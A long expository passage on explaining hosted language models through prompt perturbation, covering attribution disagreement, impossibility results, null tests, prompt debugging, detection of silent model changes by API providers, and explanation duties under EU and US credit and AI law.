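Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted methods as disagreeing if they gave different top features, ordered the features differently or gave opposite signs. All but one thought the scores were not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a formula and SHAP returns shares of the model's output.

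Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For the upgrade prompt with k = 2, the top two units are A and B by Shapley value, but C and either A or B by leave-one-out, where A and B tie at zero. The feature agreement is 0.5, the lowest possible when selecting two of three units. The measure needs a baseline, because two lists of five units, each drawn at random from the same ten, would also have an average agreement of 0.5.

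Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

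*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Callers can't apply this to a hosted model because they can't retrain it. Agreement also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, since two methods that agree may share the same fault.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. Leave-one-out and Shapley values do so on the upgrade prompt because they measure different things. It makes sense to check first whether the two methods used the same units, replacement text, scalarizer and neighbourhood. If they did, the tester can look for a prompt on which the two explanations predict different answers, and send it to the model.

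### What attribution scores leave undetermined

Some questions about a model have answers that attribution scores do not contain, however carefully someone computes them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a family of methods that includes SHAP. (The journal *PNAS* published the paper in 2024.) They consider a user who wants to distinguish two possible behaviours near a particular case, such as whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. The main theorem has four premises:

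1. The method is *complete*. This is the adding-up property of Shapley values, with the model's average output over a set of baseline cases as the starting point.
2. The method is *linear*. If the model only adds together separate functions of each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The feature can take a range of values around its current one, and some baseline cases lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
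4. The model may be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near this case with a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

Under these premises, any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the scores alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the minimum probability that the user is right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the minimum probability that the user is right when the second is. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which is as well as the formula allows any method to do.

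A lender's assistant with one feature, income, shows why. Suppose it gives an applicant who earns £50,000 a 60% chance of approval. The baseline applicants earn £20,000 and £80,000 and have chances of 30% and 50%, which average 40%. Completeness fixes the score for income at 60 − 40 = 20 points. The score would be 20 whether the chance of approval was rising or falling slightly at £50,000, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning a little more would help. The proof uses linearity to extend this construction to models with many features.

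The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is also complete and linear, did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the tests used a language model.

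Because of the third premise, the theorem as stated doesn't cover a unit of a prompt that is only ever present or absent, which has just two values. The theorem applies more naturally to quantities in a prompt, such as an income or the number of days overdue.

Whole units have a similar problem. A second assistant whose score always rises by 0.317 when A is included, 0.317 when B is included and 0.267 when C is included would have the same Shapley values as the assistant in the upgrade example. Yet removing A would lower the second assistant's score by 0.317 and leave the first one's unchanged, and nobody could use the Shapley values to tell which assistant they had.

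The theorem does not apply to some narrower claims. If the model is known to be linear, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover its behaviour exactly. For a very small change to the input, the gradient gives the effect on the output.

For other questions, they recommend querying the model directly. Suppose a feature can vary over a distance δ, and the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user wants to know whether the output ever moves by at least ε. With n random queries, the user will never raise a false alarm and will detect a real effect with a guaranteed chance of

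sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. When ten features vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis requires roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Random replies would raise that number further. But a manager with one specific question, such as whether the customer would have got the upgrade with an invoice 20 days overdue, can change that one line and compare the refusal rates.

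*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information, as income and savings might. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different features. A ranking of the features that stays the same across these models must be wrong for at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. A deployer could face this problem when a provider replaces a model with a new version that answers just as well.

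### Several explanations that fit equally well

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI systems are prone to similar false findings. In one experiment, simple classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal values of BERT, a language model. At every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than classifiers that used copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or language.

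The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For LIME, the questions are the scores of perturbed prompts, the form is a linear formula, and the measure is the weighted squared error. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

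average error of e = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The paper separates four ways to go wrong:

- The estimate may be noisy.
- Every explanation of the permitted form may fit badly, as linear formulas do when units are redundant.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measured quantity may not match the claim, as when someone deletes a sentence and draws conclusions about contradicting it.

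When several explanations fit equally well, the task is not *identifiable*. In the paper's example, a system copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two components, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. "Only the first component matters", "only the second matters" and "both matter" all predict the output perfectly. Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't help because two are equally short, and observing the system for longer doesn't help either. The researcher has to intervene by setting one component to 0 and leaving the other alone. When the input is 1, the output stays at 1 whichever component the researcher sets to 0, so neither component is the only one that matters.

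The two mentions of the unpaid bill have the same structure, so a tester has to remove each one separately and then both together. In a long prompt, many combinations will remain untested, and more than one explanation may fit all the replies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

### A null test for a hosted model

A *null test* runs the same analysis on a case in which there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mainly uses networks with random weights, which a caller can't substitute for a hosted model. The paper also lists shuffled data as an option, and this needs no access to the weights. For a support prompt with 20 units, the test could work as follows:

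1. Send 250 perturbations of the prompt, dropping each unit with probability one half, and score the replies.
2. Fit a linear formula to 200 of the scores. Record T, the correlation between its predictions and the other 50 scores.
3. Shuffle all 250 scores among the perturbations, which breaks any link between the missing units and the replies, and repeat step 2.
4. Shuffle B times in total and calculate

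p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 shuffles equal or exceed the real T, p is 4/100, or 0.04. With only 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The shuffles reuse the saved replies, so they need no further calls.

A low p shows only that removing units affects the replies in a way that the formula can partly predict, which is almost certain if one of the units is the customer's request. To test whether a particular unit matters, the company can record the largest absolute coefficient from each shuffle. If the absolute value of the unit's real coefficient is larger than 95% of these maxima, chance is unlikely to have produced it, even as the largest of 20 coefficients.

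In a sham run, the company sends the original prompt 250 times unchanged, while the software records which units it would have removed each time. Any unit that stands out in the resulting heat map does so by chance. The sham run takes as many calls as the explanation itself, but it checks the whole procedure, including the scalarizer and the colour scale.

Deleting any text from the prompt may change the reply, whatever the text says, and neither control accounts for this. To check for it, the company can add a few irrelevant sentences to the prompt, such as "The customer's office is on the second floor", and score them with the rest. If removing one of these changes the reply as much as removing the invoice line does, the invoice line's score is not evidence that its content mattered.

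A model's operator could still make explanations of this kind misleading, so they cannot by themselves certify a provider that does not cooperate.

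## Uses and limits for developers

A developer who builds a service on a hosted model controls most of the prompt. An explanation helps her if it leads to an edit that stops a mistake, and she can test this by making the edit.

### Debugging a wrong answer

Suppose the shop's assistant refuses to take back boots that a customer bought at full price 12 days ago, although the shop accepts returns for 30 days. With text-only access, a debugging session might go like this:

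1. Send the same prompt 20 times. The assistant refuses 14 times, which gives the developer a refusal rate to compare against.
2. Remove each of the prompt's 15 sentences in turn, with 20 calls for each version. Most versions still produce 12 to 16 refusals, a spread that chance could explain. Without "Clearance items, including boots and sandals, are final sale", the assistant refuses only once.
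3. Remove parts of that sentence. Without "including boots and sandals", the assistant refuses twice, so it was probably applying the clearance rule to all boots.
4. Edit the prompt. The new text is "Clearance items are final sale. Full-price items, including boots and sandals, follow the 30-day rule." The assistant no longer refuses in any of 20 calls.
5. Run the old and new prompts on fresh cases, including some that the assistant should refuse, such as clearance boots.

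Deleting the whole clearance sentence would also have stopped the mistake, but the assistant might then have accepted clearance boots. Attribution scores point to text that influenced an answer, and that text may be correct and necessary.

The fresh cases matter because the developer chose the edit for its effect on one prompt. Even if the new prompt produces no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. She also has to test the edit on the hosted model. She might identify the right sentence using an open proxy, but Chlenski and colleagues found that proxies barely predicted how new instructions would change another model's answers.

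CafGa, the tool from Boyle and colleagues, automates the removals. Its interactive mode sends only as many perturbations as the interface can answer within a time limit. At five a second, it can send 300 in a minute, while the SHAP library's sampling code, which CafGa uses, allows more than 2,000. Quick explanations are therefore noisier, and it is worth repeating one before editing a prompt based on it. Both groups in the user study found CafGa helpful, but the four participants without machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the six with experience.

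### Shortening prompts and removing harmful examples

Developers often put solved examples in a prompt to show the model what to do, and they pay for those tokens on every call. Liu and colleagues used Kernel SHAP to score the examples in GPT-4o prompts, then removed the least important ones, keeping accuracy above 90% of its original level. They did this 15 times on each of eight question sets, using explanations from GPT-4o and from Qwen 2.5 proxies that had passed their screening test.

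Compression guided by direct explanations removed 60.5% of the examples on average, and compression guided by proxy explanations removed 55.4%, which is 91.7% as much. Two specialised compression methods, AttnComp and LLMLingua, removed about 50%. But random deletion removed 45.9%, so the 91.7% figure overstates how well the proxies did. Their improvement over random deletion was about two-thirds of that from direct explanations. The paper also describes the compression as causing no performance loss, although its rule would allow accuracy to fall from 80% to 72%.

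A proxy can still be the better choice. Suppose a prompt contains 2,000 tokens of examples, and direct explanations would save about 100 more tokens per call than proxy ones. At the GPT-4o price of $2.50 per million tokens, the extra saving is worth $0.00025 per call. Explaining 50 questions directly takes 50,000 calls, which cost about $125 if the average call includes half of the examples. The developer would recover the $125 only after half a million calls.

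Liu and colleagues also added poisoned examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. This was its accuracy afterwards:

| Task | Direct explanations | Proxy explanations | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 94.2% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 93.7% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 91.5% | 90.7% | 79.6% |

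The proxies came much closer to direct explanations here than in the compression test, but the poisoning was severe and affected ordinary questions. An example that misled the model only about one company's products would barely change its overall accuracy, and the scores might not reveal it unless the developer's test questions mentioned that company.

### Tools and the access they need

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from IBM with three explanation methods: MExGen, CELL and Token Highlighter. CELL searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the reply in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original reply. It runs each edited prompt, so the edit it returns has already worked. Token Highlighter uses gradients, so it works only on models that developers can run themselves.

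| Tool | What it produces | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen (in ICX360) | Scores for sentences, phrases or words | Text only or log-probabilities |
| CELL (in ICX360) | An edited prompt that changes the reply | Text only |
| Token Highlighter (in ICX360) | Scores for tokens, phrases or sentences | Weights |
| CafGa | Scores for units that the user chooses | Text only |
| SHAP library | Scores for each input token, separately for each output token | Calls through an interface |
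| Captum | Scores from several methods, including LIME and SHAP | A model the developer runs |
| ContextCite | Scores for sentences in a supplied text | A model the developer runs |

The entries for the SHAP library, Captum and ContextCite are based on a comparison that Wei and colleagues published in November 2025 to show what their own toolkit adds, and the software may have changed since. Programmers can also do more with the SHAP library than the comparison suggests. CafGa, for example, uses the library's sampling code to score whole phrases. ICX360 has ready-made connections only for models from the Hugging Face library and models that run on vLLM, a program for hosting open models. A developer who wants to explain a closed model may have to write a connection herself.

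Cloud platforms can withdraw their own explanation features. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared six explanation frameworks, and Google's Vertex Explainable AI was the only one that a cloud platform ran as a service. Google Cloud deprecated it on 16 March 2026 and will shut down its interfaces on 16 March 2027. A method that only sends prompts and compares replies does not depend on such a service.

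### When the model changes behind its name

An explanation holds only for the version of the service that produced the replies, so it can go out of date, as a proxy test can. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. It listed the change in its public changelog, but a developer who hadn't read it would have kept requesting the old model by name.

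Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose a check that needs only text:

1. Save about ten replies to each of 25 prompts.
2. Collect the same number again later.
3. For each prompt, count how often two replies have the same token at the same position. If nothing has changed, replies from different dates should match as often as replies from the same date.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two dates many times. If the real difference exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones, the service has probably changed.

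In simulations with open models, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower numerical precision or a watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. However, when the test compared characters rather than tokens, it missed a switch between two models in the same family, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, a quarter of the time.

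*Model Equality Testing* is also useful for checking resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both answered differently from the official versions. A developer who buys access this way may be explaining a different model from the one advertised.

Hourly monitoring requires a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes one that sends the letter "x" and checks for shifts in the average log-probabilities of the first output token. It flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in about four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although one was in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Also, only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to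 many providers, returned log-probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues get similar sensitivity from text alone by finding prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied at a temperature of zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the tokens then stops appearing. If nothing has changed, three new replies to one such prompt will still all match a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence. The chance of the replies matching on each of five prompts is about one in 1,000. Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirection.

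These results provide little evidence about the most capable closed models. Chauvin and colleagues monitored cheap endpoints, which averaged $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The method also needs a low temperature and a visible first token, but GPT-6 Astra does not let users set the temperature or see its reasoning.

A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for hosts that secretly send a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Honest hosts also differ from one another, such as in their temperature or default system prompt. Once the tests allowed for these differences, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected the substitution from 200 requests. *API-TAIL*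 measures how unlikely each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for temperature, and counts the outliers. It caught the main substitute model 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the advertised model and the type of request. But it needs the advertised model's weights, so customers of GPT or Claude cannot use it.

A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, a weakness noted in the rank-based paper. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies benchmark evasion, among other attacks.

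A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by repeating part of the explanation. In the boots example, the original prompt produced 14 refusals in 20 calls, and the version without "including boots and sandals" produced two. Rerunning both prompts takes 40 calls. If they now produce 14 and 13 refusals, the developer can tell that the old explanation no longer holds without knowing what the provider changed.

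### A log that makes an explanation reproducible

Wang and colleagues designed a system that records the data, model, explanation method and settings behind each explanation, so that someone can rerun it with the same settings or different ones. They built it for image-recognition services. A generative model needs a fuller record because its replies vary and its prompt may come from several sources:

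| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Service | The provider, the model name requested, any version identifier returned, and the time of every call |
| Request | The complete prompt, including system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results, and every setting, with a note of those left at their defaults |
| Units | Where each unit starts and ends, and what replaced it |
| Replies | The units missing from each perturbation and the full text of each reply, including errors |
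| Scoring | The scalarizer or labelling rule, and the version of any model it uses |
| Method | The attribution method, its settings, the software version and the seed used to choose perturbations |
| Change check | Replies to a fixed set of test prompts from the same day |

With this log, a colleague can recalculate the scores without calling the model. If she sends the prompts again and gets different scores, she can use the change check to help judge whether the service has changed or the first result was noise. The scalarizer's version matters because the scalarizer may use a hosted embedding model, which can also change.

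### Long agent runs

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search, receiving the result, and then either calling another tool or giving its answer. Much of its input therefore comes from its own tool calls, so removing a few words at the start can change everything that follows.

Suppose a customer asks to return "the boots I bought in March". The assistant searches the March orders, finds a pair that is past the deadline, and refuses. The developer can score the words "in March" in two ways:

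- She can *replay* the last step, deleting the words but keeping the search result. The assistant still sees the old order and refuses, so the words score zero.
- She can *rerun* the whole task without the words. The assistant now searches all orders, finds a second pair from ten days ago and approves the return, so the words get a high score.

Both scores are correct. A replay measures the direct effect of the words on the final reply, while a rerun also includes their effect on the search.

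Tool results are also awkward units for attribution. Deleting one leaves a tool request without a result, so the interface may reject the input or the model may search again. Replacing the result with a plausible alternative works better at the last step of a run, but after an earlier replacement, later steps may still refer to the original result.

Reruns avoid these contradictions but require many more model calls. With 20 units, 20 runs of each version and 40 model calls per run, the developer needs 16,800 calls. Reruns can also diverge by chance. If each step has a 5% probability of doing so, only 13% of 40-step runs will follow the original path. The tools may issue real refunds or send real emails, so the developer needs a test copy of them. Saved results are not enough, because they cover only the searches that the model made the first time.

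Khan and Bhuyan's 2026 citation test included three search agents. It covered which passages the agents cited, but not why they searched as they did.

A developer can make fewer calls by first finding the step that settled the outcome. Suppose a 40-step run ended in a refusal. She restores the run to its halfway point and lets it finish 20 times. If nearly every run ends in a refusal, the decisive step came earlier; otherwise it came later. She then repeats the test at the middle of the half that contains the step, and continues halving until one step remains. This takes about six restorations, or about 2,400 calls if each run has 20 steps left on average. She can then apply ordinary attribution to the input at that step. The search works only if the probability of refusal jumps at one step instead of rising gradually. She must also be able to restore the model's hidden reasoning along with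 the visible text, and OpenAI limits how its models' reasoning carries over between requests.

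## Uses and limits for regulators and auditors

A regulator has to ask whether an explanation satisfies a legal duty, while a developer can judge it by whether it leads to an edit that works. An organisation may have to give a person the reasons for a decision about her, or give its customers and supervisors documents that describe a system. It may also have to let an inspector examine the system itself. Removing or changing parts of a prompt helps a good deal with giving reasons, but it can supply only a small part of the documentation and is a poor substitute for inspection.

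### Reasons for a decision about a person

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. The court's appointed expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months for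 comparison.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. It must let her understand which of her data the agency used, and the complexity of the system does not justify withholding it. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

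A bank with text-only access to a hosted model can test how an applicant's income affects the model's answers without the provider's help. It changes the income in the prompt, sends the new prompt several times and records the answers.

The words "actually applied" rule out some explanations that are easier to produce, such as a heat map from an open proxy model, which describes a procedure that nobody applied to the applicant. The reasons the model generates for its output might be accurate, but the bank would have to test them first. CK's case involved a similar mismatch, and the CJEU required the agency to explain how it had reached the actual result if it differed from the one the agency had described to her.

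Attribution scores are also a worse fit than edits. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives examples of both. In one, from the international body for insurance supervisors, a driver learns that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle and 20% on her location. In the other, a borrower learns that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. *Managing explanations* suggests that the second form may suit ordinary consumers better. That form is also closer to what the CJEU described, because the driver's percentages do not show her what would have lowered her premium.

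The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore does not allow a national rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A bank that reports the results of its own edits should rarely need this procedure, because those results reveal little about the provider's model.

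The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a decision that a human signs can still fall under it. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Similar reasoning might apply to a loan officer who signs nearly everything a model recommends, although in *SCHUFA* one company produced the score and another used it.

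### Article 86 after the Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs the model's advice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

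The system's role in a decision depends on who saw its output, what else they considered and whether they could overrule it. Perturbing a prompt cannot reveal these facts, so the bank has to establish them from its own records.

The start date of this right is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. None of its amendments changes Article 86 of the AI Act, and the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On the face of the text, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

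Two other provisions may leave it with little effect for now:

- Section 1 of Chapter III contains Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. For credit assessment and the other uses listed in Annex III, it now applies from 2 December 2027. (For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.) A bank could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly, and that the legislators left its date alone when they moved the others.
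- The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service when Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Deployers count as operators. A bank that installs a credit system in 2027 and leaves it alone might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

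When the model is hosted, the second provision also leaves unclear whether a provider's switch to a new model counts as a significant change in the design of the bank's system. Until the courts or the Commission settle these points, an applicant who wants an explanation is safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a creditor who turns down an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

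The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a creditor uses a scorecard. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For an additive scorecard, each shortfall is the negative of a Shapley value with that group as the baseline. The choice of group can change the answer:

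| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |

One method gives a credit applicant's payment history as the main reason for the decision, the other gives her time in the job, and the legal commentary accepts both. The law therefore does not require a unique ranking, but the reasons must come from factors the creditor actually considered. A creditor using a hosted model has no table of points to consult, so it has to find out by experiment which factors changed the model's answer.

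The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on this subject. In the 2022 circular, it told creditors that using a complex algorithm did not excuse giving vague reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that creditors using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused credit.

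On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it did not intend to prioritise enforcement of the documents during its review. In the notice, the bureau complained that its guidance had in many instances departed from the text of the statutes, but it did not specifically criticise these two circulars. Such guidance only interprets the law, and the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons. A creditor that sends inaccurate reasons therefore faces less pressure from the CFPB but is still breaking the rule.

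The bureau has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, none of which concerns refusal notices. One affects auditors because it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. If a global surrogate shows that a lender's assistant approves fewer applicants from certain postcodes, most of whose residents are Black, that disparity is no longer enough by itself to show a violation. An experiment that changes only the applicant's stated race and finds that the answer changes too is more directly relevant, because it shows different treatment.

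### Documentation of a system

The AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than the earlier sections do. A bank that builds a credit tool on a hosted model may be the legal provider of that tool, while the company that runs the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act requires different documents from each.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems without such features. Article 13 is in Section 2 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus has postponed it to December 2027 for credit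 tools.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information about it to those who build systems on it. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Nothing on the list helps to explain an individual answer, and a provider could supply all of it while still offering text-only access.

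Outsiders cannot reconstruct most of this list from the model's replies, since no prompt can reliably reveal where the training data came from. Perturbation tests can provide some of the documentation that Article 13 requires from the builder of the credit tool. For example, the bank could report how often the answer changes when the same facts appear in a different order, or how well a global surrogate matches the tool for each group of applicants. The bank has to repeat these tests whenever the provider replaces the model.

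Bank supervisors have their own requirements, which they call model risk management. Someone independent of the developers must check that a model is sound, and senior managers must understand it well enough to challenge its results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the guidelines of five countries and concluded that banks would struggle to meet them with complex AI models. They also noted that the rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because supervisors require closer scrutiny of riskier models and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier.

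They list LIME and SHAP among the methods banks can use, and warn that the explanations may be inaccurate, may change sharply after a small change in the input, and may not hold for other cases. They also cite a finding by the Monetary Authority of Singapore that established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI are generally lacking.

In a British survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Supervisors respond to this differently. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis for such models, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates instead tells firms that a third-party model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose, which, taken literally, would exclude every closed language model.

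Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose allowing banks to use a less explainable model if it performs better and they have adequate safeguards. If a bank uses such a model to calculate how much capital it must hold, supervisors could limit the model to certain types of risk or impose an output floor, a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. A floor limits the damage even if nobody ever explains the model. The case for this approach depends on the complex model performing better, so supervisors should ask for a comparison with a simple one. In Han and colleagues' heart-risk study, the formula distilled from GPT-4 did no better than the standard calculator when both used the same variables.

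On 17 April 2026, soon after that paper appeared, three US federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

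The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank assesses loans with a hosted language model, the guidance does not cover that model, nor would it cover a fixed rule that declines anyone whose debts exceed a set share of income. It would cover a statistical scorecard. If the bank fitted a regression to imitate the language model and relied on the regression's estimates, the guidance could cover the regression even though it does not cover the language model.

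### Access for inspection

An auditor may have to decide whether a company's documents and explanations are true. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending prompts and reading replies is not enough for this. They compare this black-box access with *white-box* access, which lets an auditor examine and modify the model's weights and internal values, and *outside-the-box* access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

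Access to a model's weights can help auditors find rare failures. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses one application in 100,000 because of an unusual phrase. An auditor who sends 10,000 random applications has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 is about 0.095. With access to the weights, she can use gradients to search for phrases that push the model towards refusal. This search may fail, but it is more efficient than guessing.

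White-box access also lets auditors test components separately. If a filter blocks a harmful reply, a caller sees only that the service behaved well. An auditor with fuller access can switch the filter off and examine the model behind it. She can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether a capability it appears to lack returns easily. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can be unreliable, and that black-box tests give developers little help in fixing the problems they reveal.

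Companies may object that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors, legally bound to confidentiality, could work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

Their case is strongest when an auditor has to show that a failure is absent. Black-box tests can be quite sufficient to show that a failure exists. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's assistant 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, one typical of a majority group and one of a minority. In 948 pairs the two answers agree. In 40 pairs the assistant refuses only the minority applicant, and in 12 only the majority one. If the name made no difference, the 52 disagreements should split about evenly. The standard test divides the gap by the square root of the total:

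z = (40 − 12) / √52 = 3.9

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 audits. The auditor has shown, without knowing anything about the network, that the name affects decisions, and the company cannot rebut this by arguing that the internal mechanism looks fair.

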